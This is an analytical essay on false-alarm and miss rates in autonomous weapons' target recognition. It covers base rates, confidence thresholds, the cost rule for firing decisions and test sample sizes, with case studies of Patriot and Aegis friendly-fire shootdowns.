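Let p be the chance that the weapon mislabels one non-target, and n the number of non-targets. The chance that it gets one right is 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all n right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

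Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a weapon mislabels one civilian truck in 10,000 (p = 0.0001) and an area contains 10,000 of them (n = 10,000), the probability that it mislabels at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent.

| False alarm rate | Expected false alarms among 10,000 trucks | Chance of at least one | Precision with 20 military trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
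| 1% | 100 | Almost 100% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 10 | More than 99.9% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% | 99% |

When p is small, the chance of at least one false alarm depends almost entirely on n × p. A weapon with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent reaches the same 63 per cent chance after only 100 civilian trucks. To keep the chance below 5 per cent among 10,000 trucks, the rate would have to be about 1 in 195,000. The risk also builds up with repeated use, so a 5 per cent chance on each mission becomes a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over 30 missions.

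### Repeated looks at the same object

The estimate so far assumes one look at each truck, but a circling drone may see the same truck many times. If the 1 per cent rate applies to each look and the errors are independent, ten looks give each civilian truck a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The expected number of trucks wrongly labelled at least once then rises from 100 to about 956.

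Repeated looks can also reduce false alarms if the weapon requires them to agree. The next table again assumes independent errors.

| Rule for labelling a truck as a target | Military trucks labelled | Civilian trucks labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Two looks, either is enough | 20 | 199 | 9% |
| Two looks, both must agree | 18 | 1 | 95% |

Requiring agreement removes 99 of the 100 false alarms and misses only one more military truck. It seldom works this well in practice, because two images taken a moment apart show the same truck from nearly the same angle in the same light. If the images are effectively identical, the second label repeats the first, and all three rules give 19 correct detections and 100 false alarms. A second look helps more if it comes from another direction or a different kind of sensor.

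An evaluator needs to know whether a stated error rate applies to one frame, one object or one flight. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames of a truck. If errors were independent, a 1 per cent error rate per frame would mean that the weapon mislabelled 95 per cent of civilian trucks at least once in that time. In reality the errors would cluster, with some trucks mislabelled in almost every frame and most in none. A tester who counts frames could record one frequently mislabelled truck as almost 300 false alarms.

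### Errors with a shared cause

A weapon tends to make the same error on similar objects. Suppose the 10,000 civilian trucks consist of 100 models with 100 identical trucks each, and the weapon mislabels either every truck of a model or none. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mislabelling each model, the expected number of false alarms is still 1. But the chance of any false alarm is only about 1 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent for independent errors, and mislabelling a model means labelling all 100 of its trucks as targets. In this case, the formula for independent errors overstates the chance of any false alarm and greatly understates the chance of many at once.

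Twenty munitions that run the same software and fly over the same car park should not count as 20 independent trials, because the same fault can affect all of them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that autonomous weapons of one type could all fail together, and that a single weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A person who must approve each attack has a chance to stop the weapon after the first mistake. Scharre argues that the possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long it takes someone to correct the failure.

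Errors can share a cause that lies outside the weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired at phantom targets in the 1991 Gulf War, and an Army official later attributed this to electronic noise from other American equipment. Such errors do not depend on how many real objects are in view, so counting aircraft would not have predicted them. Any battery near the same source of noise could have had the same problem.

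### How crowding causes misses

Crowding can also make a weapon miss real targets, even if it finds nearly all of them when they are alone.

The simplest reason is that objects hide one another. If other vehicles block the drone's view of 30 per cent of the military trucks throughout its flight, a recall of 95 per cent on visible trucks becomes 66.5 per cent overall. Trucks in a dense column or a car park are harder to see than trucks spaced out on a test range.

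The software that removes duplicate detections can also cause misses. A detector often draws several boxes around one truck. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit. The software calculates overlap the same way as in detector tests.

Suppose two trucks stand close together, and each fills a box of the same height and 100 pixels wide. If one box is 25 pixels to the right of the other, they share 75 pixels of width and together cover 125, so their overlap is 75/125, or 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the software treats them as one truck and deletes the lower-scoring box. If the boxes are 50 pixels apart, the overlap is only 0.33 and the software keeps both. An engineer could raise the limit to 0.7 to keep both trucks in the closer pair, but the software would then also keep more duplicate boxes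 around single trucks, which testers count as false alarms.

A tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, can confuse neighbouring objects. When a military truck passes behind a civilian one at a junction, the tracker may swap their labels, producing both a false alarm and a missed target. Testing the classifier on separate photographs would not reveal this error, because the classifier may have labelled both trucks correctly in every frame where they were visible.

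Finally, the weapon may run out of processing time or ammunition. If 80 objects are in view and the processor can examine only 50 before they leave, recall falls from 95 to about 59 per cent, assuming it picks them at random. In air defence, false alarms can use up the ammunition needed for real targets. Suppose a battery has 16 interceptors and faces 10 missiles and 30 decoys, all of which it labels as missiles. If it fires one interceptor at each object in random order, it will engage only 4 of the 10 missiles on average and leave 6 unengaged, even though its recall is 100 per cent. An evaluator should therefore count targets engaged as well as targets recognised.

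### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how a rare error can become likely when there are enough non-targets. The Patriot system's task was to shoot down tactical ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance.

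Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also fired at two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days, which the Board describes as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1 (the exact figure is nearer 4,600). If each of the roughly 60 Patriot fire units had observed every sortie once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. The real number is unknown, because no unit saw every flight and some saw the same aircraft repeatedly, but the Board put the possible total "in the millions". If each of 2.5 million independent observations carried a one-in-a-million chance of a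 wrong engagement, the probability of at least one wrong engagement would be more than 90 per cent.

The apparent error rate for the same two mistaken shootdowns depends on the denominator. They amount to about 1 error in 20,500 sorties, but only about 1 in 1.2 million of those assumed observations. If the Patriots fired only at the nine missiles and these two aircraft, their precision was 9/11, or 82 per cent.

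An average rate also doesn't show how the risk was distributed. The main electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft, identification friend or foe (IFF), sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. An aircraft that can't answer is at risk from every battery it passes. The Board found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

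That happened to a British Tornado returning to a base in Kuwait on 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how several failures combined:

- The Patriot computer classified missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.
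- The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
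- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower. This would have reduced the overlap between missiles and descending aircraft, but the system might then have missed a type of missile that Iraq was not known to have.

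Two days later, a Patriot radar "illuminated" an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile to destroy the radar (Bertuccelli, 2004). Nobody was hurt. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site, so this was a human false alarm triggered by a friendly radar.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his last email home, White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). The battery had identified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified an air-defence headquarters, which also designated it a missile, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on automated system failures. If the headquarters relied on the battery's data, its agreement added little evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

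Automation played a large part in these shootdowns, but the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was not strictly an autonomous weapon, because its crew decided to launch. (The British inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because it was operating without its usual links to headquarters.) The Defense Science Board describes Patriot operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

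The Board's remedies affect different parts of the calculation. Repairing the IFF would reduce the chance of error for each aircraft, and safe return corridors would keep aircraft away from areas where a Patriot might misclassify them as missiles. More operator control could stop some of the remaining errors before launch, but only if operators had enough time and information to recognize the computer's errors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time and an incomplete picture of the airspace.

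### Air-defence errors since 2024

In the best-documented recent case, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the cruiser's group, and the cruiser's crew mistook jets returning to an aircraft carrier for more missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship fired at two jets within about a minute and targeted a third without firing. The first jet's crew ejected, and the second missile passed just behind its target. The Navy published its inquiry a year after the incident.

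Three misidentifications in a few minutes were unlikely to be independent. The two jets that the ship fired at were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew wrongly believed that their IFF and data link were working. A Navy officer quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that the ship's IFF problem also affected other ships with the Aegis combat system, which processes sensor data and controls weapons. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

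Automation helped to create the false picture, but the ship's commander decided to fire, and investigators found that decision wrong given all the information available. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, weak backup from the crew and poor cohesion in the group, but did not mention the faulty equipment. Human control also failed to prevent a second launch. The officer responsible for monitoring the battle gave no order to stop firing until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, long after the second missile was launched.

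Both kinds of error occurred in Kuwait within about a day of each other in March 2026, early in the American war with Iran. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. Radar had not detected the drone, and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests crowded airspace caused the miss.

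The next morning, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. US Central Command at first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that suspicion soon moved from ground-based missiles to a Kuwaiti fighter. An American official quoted in the EurAsian Times said one pilot launched three missiles, and AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones. In these early accounts a person chose the targets, so the case is evidence about crowded airspace rather than autonomous weapons.

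A further American loss followed on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 went down after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Iran had launched several drones and missiles towards shipping and American forces beforehand. The investigation is still open, and the military has not said whether automation contributed.

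People can also make this kind of error when there may be no real target. In September 2025, during a period of alarm about unexplained drones, Danish soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. *‘They just shot at a plane’* (sUAS News, 2026) relays evidence from the broadcaster TV2 suggesting that it may have been a passenger plane. If there were no hostile drones nearby, the base rate was zero, and anything the soldiers fired at would have been a false alarm however carefully they looked.

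## Choosing how sure the system must be before it fires

Before an army can use an autonomous weapon, someone has to set its threshold. A reviewer should ask who set it, for which area, and on what evidence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that the designers who program a weapon's threshold may weigh false alarms and missed targets differently from its operators. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, expect each state to set its own thresholds for action according to its appetite for risk.

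A developer's public account may answer none of these questions. The Swedish company Scaleout makes software for a drone that searches for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. According to its article *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a drone that has lost sight of its target begins its final approach when it finds the target again "above a confidence threshold". The article does not state the threshold's value, who chose it or what evidence supports it. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the screen showed an identification probability of 89 per cent and the drone fired automatically. A reviewer would want to know whether 89 out of 100 such identifications are correct, and in what surroundings.

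In a January 2026 test of Scaleout's software, a drone ranked several objects, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and struck it. InternetUA reports that people had set the parameters beforehand and that a pilot on standby did not intervene. So any human judgement about how sure the drone had to be came before take-off.

### The curve of recall against false alarm rate

In the earlier example, the area has 20 military and 10,000 civilian trucks, and military trucks score 4 on average and civilian trucks 0. To cut the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.01 per cent, the commander has to raise the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72. Recall then falls from 95 to about 61 per cent, and the army should expect about 12 correct detections and 1 false alarm, instead of 19 correct detections and 100 false alarms. If the average scores are only 2 apart, recall at the higher threshold is about 4 per cent, which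 gives about 1 correct detection and 1 false alarm.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Recall, averages 4 apart | Recall, averages 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 1% | 100 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 61% | 4% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 40% | 1% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every threshold. Karlson and colleagues note that engineers have long used it to judge target recognition. Changing the threshold only moves the weapon to another point on its curve, while better data or a better classifier can raise the curve, giving higher recall at the same false alarm rate.

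Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. With averages 2 apart the area is 0.92, but the weapon finds only 4 per cent of its targets at the setting the commander wants. A safety claim concerns one classifier at one threshold, so the figures at that threshold matter more than a summary across all thresholds. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote guidance on safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, make a similar point about average precision.

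A high threshold also does little to separate real targets from look-alikes that score the same. If 500 of the 10,000 civilian trucks are old army trucks, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 cuts the expected false alarms from about 570 to 306. But correct detections fall from 19 to 12, so precision rises only from 3 to 4 per cent. No higher threshold would improve on that, because the old trucks outnumber the military ones 25 to 1 at every score.

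Choosing a threshold requires scores from both targets and non-targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reaches this conclusion about systems that flag suspects. A developer who has tested the system only on civilian trucks can set a false alarm rate but can't know how many targets it will miss.

### The cost rule

The curve shows the available settings but not which is best. One way to choose is to assign a number to how bad each type of error is. Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, given its sensor data. Let c_FP be how much worse it is to attack an object that is not a target than to hold fire, and c_FN how much worse it is to miss a real target than to attack it.

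- Expected cost of attacking = (1 − p) × c_FP
- Expected cost of holding fire = p × c_FN

Attacking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

Attack only if p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If a wrong attack and a miss are equally bad, the weapon should attack anything more likely than not to be a target. If a wrong attack is 9 times as bad as a miss, the probability that the object is a target has to exceed 90 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 99 per cent.

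Medical researchers already publish such ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to software that decides whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. It evaluates seven ratios, giving a miss between 0.1 and 9 times the weight of a false positive. The required probability falls from 91 to 10 per cent as that weight increases. A weapon's developer could publish the same kind of table.

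The choice of ratio can go unnoticed when it is set as a technical parameter. In a numerical example of an autonomous weapon, Douer and Meyer use a ratio of 2/3, which treats a wrong engagement as less serious than a miss. Under the cost rule, that weapon should attack anything with more than a 40 per cent chance of being a target. They chose the number to illustrate a model and later varied it, but setting it in a real weapon would be a decision about civilians' lives.

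### Why a threshold for one area is wrong for another

To apply the cost rule, we must use the base rate to convert the classifier's score into a probability. When the average scores for military and civilian trucks are 4 apart, a military truck is e^(4s − 8) times as likely as a civilian truck to produce a score of s. Multiplying this number by the ratio of military to civilian trucks in the area gives the odds that a truck with that score is military.

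A military truck is about 45 times as likely as a civilian truck to produce a score of 2.95. Where there are 5 civilian trucks to each military one, the odds that a truck with this score is military are 45 to 5, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 per cent. Where there are 500 civilian trucks to each military one, the odds are 45 to 500, a probability of only 8 per cent.

| Trucks in the area | Score needed for 90% | False alarm rate | Recall |
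|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 military, 10,000 civilian | 2.95 | 0.16% | 85% |
| 20 military, 10,000 civilian | 4.10 | 0.002% | 46% |

An army that moved the weapon from the first area to the second without changing the threshold should expect 17 correct detections and 16 false alarms. With the right threshold for the second area, it should expect 9 correct detections and 0.2 false alarms. Precision is then about 98 per cent rather than 90, because 90 per cent is the probability that a truck that only just passes is military. If the average scores were only 2 apart, the required score in the second area would be 5.2, and the weapon would find fewer than one military truck in 1,000. Following the cost rule would then in effect mean not using the weapon there.

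Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and more environments. Each will have its own base rate, so a threshold's success in one is not evidence that it will suit another.

### Whether a protected life can be a cost

Many people object to entering a civilian's life in a formula at all. They argue that an army may not trade lives for military gain at a fixed rate. A designer also has to set the weight given to a life before anyone knows whether a truck struck by mistake will be empty or carrying a family. The ICRC (2026) objects to the loss of human judgement in decisions over life and death, and stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that "AI computes; it does not judge."

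The usual reply is that any weapon that fires on less than certainty implies a ratio, even if nobody names it. A threshold probability of p implies that a wrong attack is p/(1 − p) times as bad as a miss. If the 89 per cent in Scaleout's demonstration was a true probability, the drone's setting implied a ratio of at most about 8 to 1. Armed forces also already put numbers on civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the "Non-combatant Casualty Value", taken from American military practice, to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm.

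The reply is right that some ratio is unavoidable, but that doesn't mean an army should choose its threshold by minimising total cost. It could instead cap the false alarm rate at 0.01 per cent everywhere, so that every civilian truck runs the same risk each time the weapon examines it. That cap implies a ratio of about 2 to 1 in the area with few military trucks and about 190 to 1 in the area with many. Minimising total cost keeps the ratio at 9 to 1 in both areas, but it exposes a civilian truck in the area with many military trucks to nearly 80 times the risk of one in the other area.

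The disagreement is about whether civilians are owed equal protection wherever they live, or whether the risk to them may rise with the number of targets nearby. An army could also calculate both thresholds and use the higher, though it would then miss more targets. International law also limits how much doubt an attacker may accept, and that limit applies however the army weighs false alarms against misses.

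### When scores stop matching real probabilities

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the real frequencies, so that 80 per cent of the objects scoring 0.8 are targets.

Bloomfield and colleagues discuss two methods of measuring a network's confidence that separated right from wrong answers about equally well, although a threshold of 0.7 under one was comparable to 0.9 under the other. They conclude that a buyer can't write a fixed threshold into a weapon's requirements. The requirements should specify the error rates, and the developer should find a suitable threshold each time it trains or retrains the model.

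Even a calibrated score can become wrong in a new place. If only the base rate has changed, someone who knows the new rate can correct the score by multiplying the odds as above. A change in how the objects look is harder to correct. Suppose snow raises the average score of civilian trucks from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 4.10, the expected number of false alarms among 10,000 trucks rises from 0.2 to about 10, and no one can detect the change from an individual score. Correcting it requires reliably labeled images from the new conditions.

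Scaleout acknowledges that Arctic surroundings, camouflage and new target classes degrade a model's performance. Its remedy is to train on field data and send updated models to the drones "without manual intervention". But if Bloomfield and colleagues are right, every such update needs a new threshold, and somebody should check it before the drones fly.

### Alternatives to a single threshold

A system can decline to decide when it is unsure. Bloomfield and colleagues measure how often such a system is confidently wrong and how often it is confidently right, each as a share of all inputs. On a collection of German road signs, some methods were confidently wrong on less than 0.1 per cent of inputs and confidently right on more than 80 per cent. The share they get confidently right is much smaller on harder tasks. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes software for sorting hospital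 encounters that was right 35 per cent of the time when it decided every case. Its accuracy rose to 64 per cent when it decided only 23 per cent of cases, and to 98.6 per cent when it decided fewer than 1 in 100.

An uncertain weapon can hold fire, much as an uncertain self-driving car can stop. But holding fire has the same effect as a higher threshold unless the weapon uses the time to gather more data, perhaps by flying round to the other side of the truck. Suppose the weapon attacks trucks that score above 4.10 and treats those between 2.33 and 4.10 as doubtful. In the area with 20 military trucks, about 110 trucks are doubtful and 10 of these are military, so holding fire on all the doubtful trucks gives up half the targets.

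The army could refer the doubtful trucks to a person instead. If the weapon refers 10 military trucks and 100 civilian ones, and the person has independent information and correctly judges 90 per cent of each group, they will approve attacks on 9 military trucks and 10 civilian ones. More than half of the approvals are wrong, despite the person's accuracy, because most of the referred trucks are civilian.

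Requiring the person and the machine to agree on every attack would be safer. In the combinations Devitt and colleagues set out, a protected object is hit only if both misjudge it, but a lawful target escapes if either does.

People who rely on the machine's information can add little protection. In Douer and Meyer's model, the human contribution to the outcome falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at separating targets from non-targets. The model assumes a rational operator in stable conditions, and a tired or frightened one may do worse.

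Sources that seem independent can also be wrong together. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make the decision in close combat, with software to flag contradictions.

Referral also takes time and a working connection. The ICRC says a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or other means of doing so. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon may have to either hold fire or act without supervision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Ministry of Defence found that they had complied with their rules of engagement.

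Limiting where the weapon operates can reduce false alarms while losing fewer targets than raising the threshold does. Suppose that 15 of the 20 military trucks use one supply road, along with only 100 civilian trucks. With the threshold back at 2.33, a weapon confined to that road should make about 14 correct detections and 1 false alarm. Searching the whole area at a threshold of 3.72 gave 12 correct detections and 1 false alarm. The army has to accept that it won't attack the 5 trucks elsewhere, and it needs a reliable count of the traffic.

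The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* proposes limits on target types and duration as well as area. Narrowing the target class to trucks that carry rocket launchers may reduce the overlap between the scores of targets and non-targets, and so reduce both false alarms and missed targets, but the weapon would no longer attack ordinary supply trucks. A shorter flight reduces the number of false alarms, but the weapon may also encounter fewer targets, so precision rises only if the chosen hours have less civilian traffic relative to targets.

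For some failures, the main safeguard left is to limit where the system operates. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous military systems, used simulation to test an agent that classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But the agent scored poorly at refraining from marking targets close to civilians, and the researchers concluded that it should not operate where bystanders are likely. A higher threshold would not have solved this, since the agent already recognised targets well.

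Limits on area depend on conditions that the enemy and the civilian population can change. An enemy who learns of the limit may move trucks off the supply road or into civilian traffic. If people fleeing the fighting increase civilian traffic on the road to 1,000 trucks, the expected number of false alarms rises from 1 to 10 with no change in the weapon.

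## Testing both error rates before use

The calculations so far have treated a weapon's error rates as known, but testers have to measure them before an army uses the weapon. They need both rates, because a weapon that never fires has no false alarms and one that fires at everything has no missed detections. Before they run the weapon and count its errors, they should choose the conditions, assemble the targets and look-alikes, decide how crowded each scene will be, and fix the threshold.

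### Choosing the conditions

Test conditions should match the intended use in sensor, height and angle of view, season, weather, and whatever the enemy does to hide. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 account by a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. When it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent in the title was the program's confidence in its own results rather than a measured accuracy.

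Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show which change reduced performance the most.

Later tests also found large losses of accuracy in new conditions. Shaya's radar networks fell from 97 to 23 per cent accuracy in new scenes, and the accuracy of the classifier that Alblas and colleagues examined ranged from 88 to 45 per cent across videos from Ukraine. Maven, an American decision-support system, identifies objects in drone and satellite images. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that it was right about 60 per cent of the time overall and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This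 fits the camouflage experiments described earlier, though he gave no test data.

To find out what causes a loss, testers should change one condition at a time or try every combination. Two viewing angles, two seasons, good and poor visibility, and three levels of crowding make 24 combinations.

Testers can edit snow into their images instead of waiting for it to fall. Alblas and colleagues added artificial snow, rain, motion blur and black bars at four strengths. This is an easy way to look for weaknesses, but editing can't add information the camera did not record. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, made "thermal" images by turning ordinary drone photographs grey and recolouring them by brightness. In these images a white lorry looks hot, and a tank with its engine running looks the same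 as one that has stood cold overnight. They also trained a separate detector for each condition, so their results do not show how well a detector trained in one condition works in another.

### Ready-made detectors on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors on military footage: six generations of the YOLO series and two versions of DETR, a newer design. Developers had trained nearly all of them on MS COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs. The researchers tested each detector as released, then trained it further on VisDrone, a collection of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs, and tested it again. The military footage is not public, so no detector could have been trained on it.

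The table gives average precision, out of 100, for the best-performing size of five of the detectors, with a required box overlap of 0.5.

| Detector | Ground view, as released | Ground view, after drone images | Air view, as released | Air view, after drone images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 29.7 | 21.9 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| YOLO-World | 28.3 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 19.2 |
| YOLO11 | 26.7 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
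| D-FINE DETR | 26.2 | 19.9 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 22.6 | 13.1 | 15.4 | 18.5 |

Training on drone images raised every detector's score on images taken from the air and lowered its score on images taken from the ground. For RT-DETR, the two changes nearly cancelled out, so its score on all the images together fell only from 29.3, the best in the study, to 27.3. Someone who saw only those totals would think the extra training had done little.

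Object size affected scores even more than viewpoint did, which matters because most objects appear small in images taken by a drone at height. Averaged over stricter overlap requirements, the best score was 58.9 for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 8.1 for objects smaller than 32 by 32.

These scores probably understate how often the detectors found a vehicle. In some images a detector drew its box around a tank's hull and left out the gun barrel, which the correct box included, so the overlap was too low to count as a detection. This error may not matter for a weapon that aims at the middle of the tank. Average precision also doesn't measure either error rate at the threshold a weapon would use. Because all the air footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, the study can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place and weather.

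Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on images from the relevant domain is still crucial. The low scores show that these ready-made detectors were not good enough, but none had been trained on the military footage, so the experiment does not measure how much such training would help.

### Look-alikes and crowding

The test objects should include every look-alike on the list that accompanies the target class, but a random sample of traffic may contain too few of the ones most easily mistaken for targets. If one civilian truck in 20 is an old army truck, a sample of 1,000 has only about 50. Testers can collect extra ones, as long as they don't pool the results. Suppose a weapon mislabels 3 of 3,000 ordinary trucks (0.1 per cent) and 300 of 3,000 old army trucks (10 per cent) as targets. The pooled false alarm rate is about 5 per cent. In an area where one truck in 20 is an old army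 truck, the expected rate is about 0.6 per cent (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10).

To measure the effect of crowding, testers can film the same military trucks spaced far apart, then in a tight column, then in a car park among 200 civilian trucks. If recall falls from 95 to 70 per cent while the trucks, light and camera height stay the same, crowding is the likely cause. The test has to run the whole system, including the tracker and the weapon's own processor. Alblas and colleagues' classifier worked on vehicles already cut out of the video frames. That was enough for their purpose, but testing on cut-out vehicles can't show whether the detection step misses vehicles or the tracker swaps labels.

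### Fixing the threshold

Testers should set the threshold using separate images and then keep it fixed. Average precision can rank results differently from precision and recall at a single threshold. Among Shuvo and colleagues' four sets of edited images, the set with light fog and motion blur came second by mean average precision (69.4), and plain greyscale came last (60.3). But they reported higher precision and recall for greyscale (73 and 67 per cent) than for fog and blur (62 and 56 per cent).

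Repeated testing on the same images can also produce a good result by luck. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a weapon's software on the same images of 10,000 civilian trucks, and each version's true rate of false alarms is 0.03 per cent. Any one version has about a 5 per cent chance of making no false alarms. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 makes none. If the engineers report only that version, its perfect score is weak evidence that its false alarm rate is low. They need to run the final test on images of trucks that they haven't used before.

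Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that if engineers keep adjusting a weapon to do well on European test ranges, its performance in a tropical country may get worse, even if the original training data included tropical scenes.

### How many objects a test needs

Suppose a weapon examines n civilian trucks and makes no false alarms. Its true false alarm rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

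(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, testers therefore have to run the weapon on about 30,000 independent civilian trucks without a false alarm. If it raises one or two, the test has to be larger.

| False alarm rate to rule out | Trucks needed with no false alarms | With one | With two |
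|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a side effect does not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect. The same question applies to weapon tests, because testers who review only the simulated attacks will miss any civilian truck that the weapon labelled as a target but did not attack. For confidence levels other than 95 per cent, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favours a more general formula. At 99 per cent the bound is about 4.6/n, which raises the number of trucks needed from 30,000 to 46,000.

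A weapon whose false-alarm rate is within the limit can easily fail a test that allows no false alarms among 30,000 trucks. If its true rate is 0.005 per cent, half the limit, it will make 1.5 false alarms on average and has only a 22 per cent chance of making none. Testing it on 63,000 trucks and allowing two false alarms raises its chance of passing to 39 per cent. The developer should set the number of trucks and the pass mark beforehand, because extending a failed test until the weapon passes would make the stated confidence level wrong.

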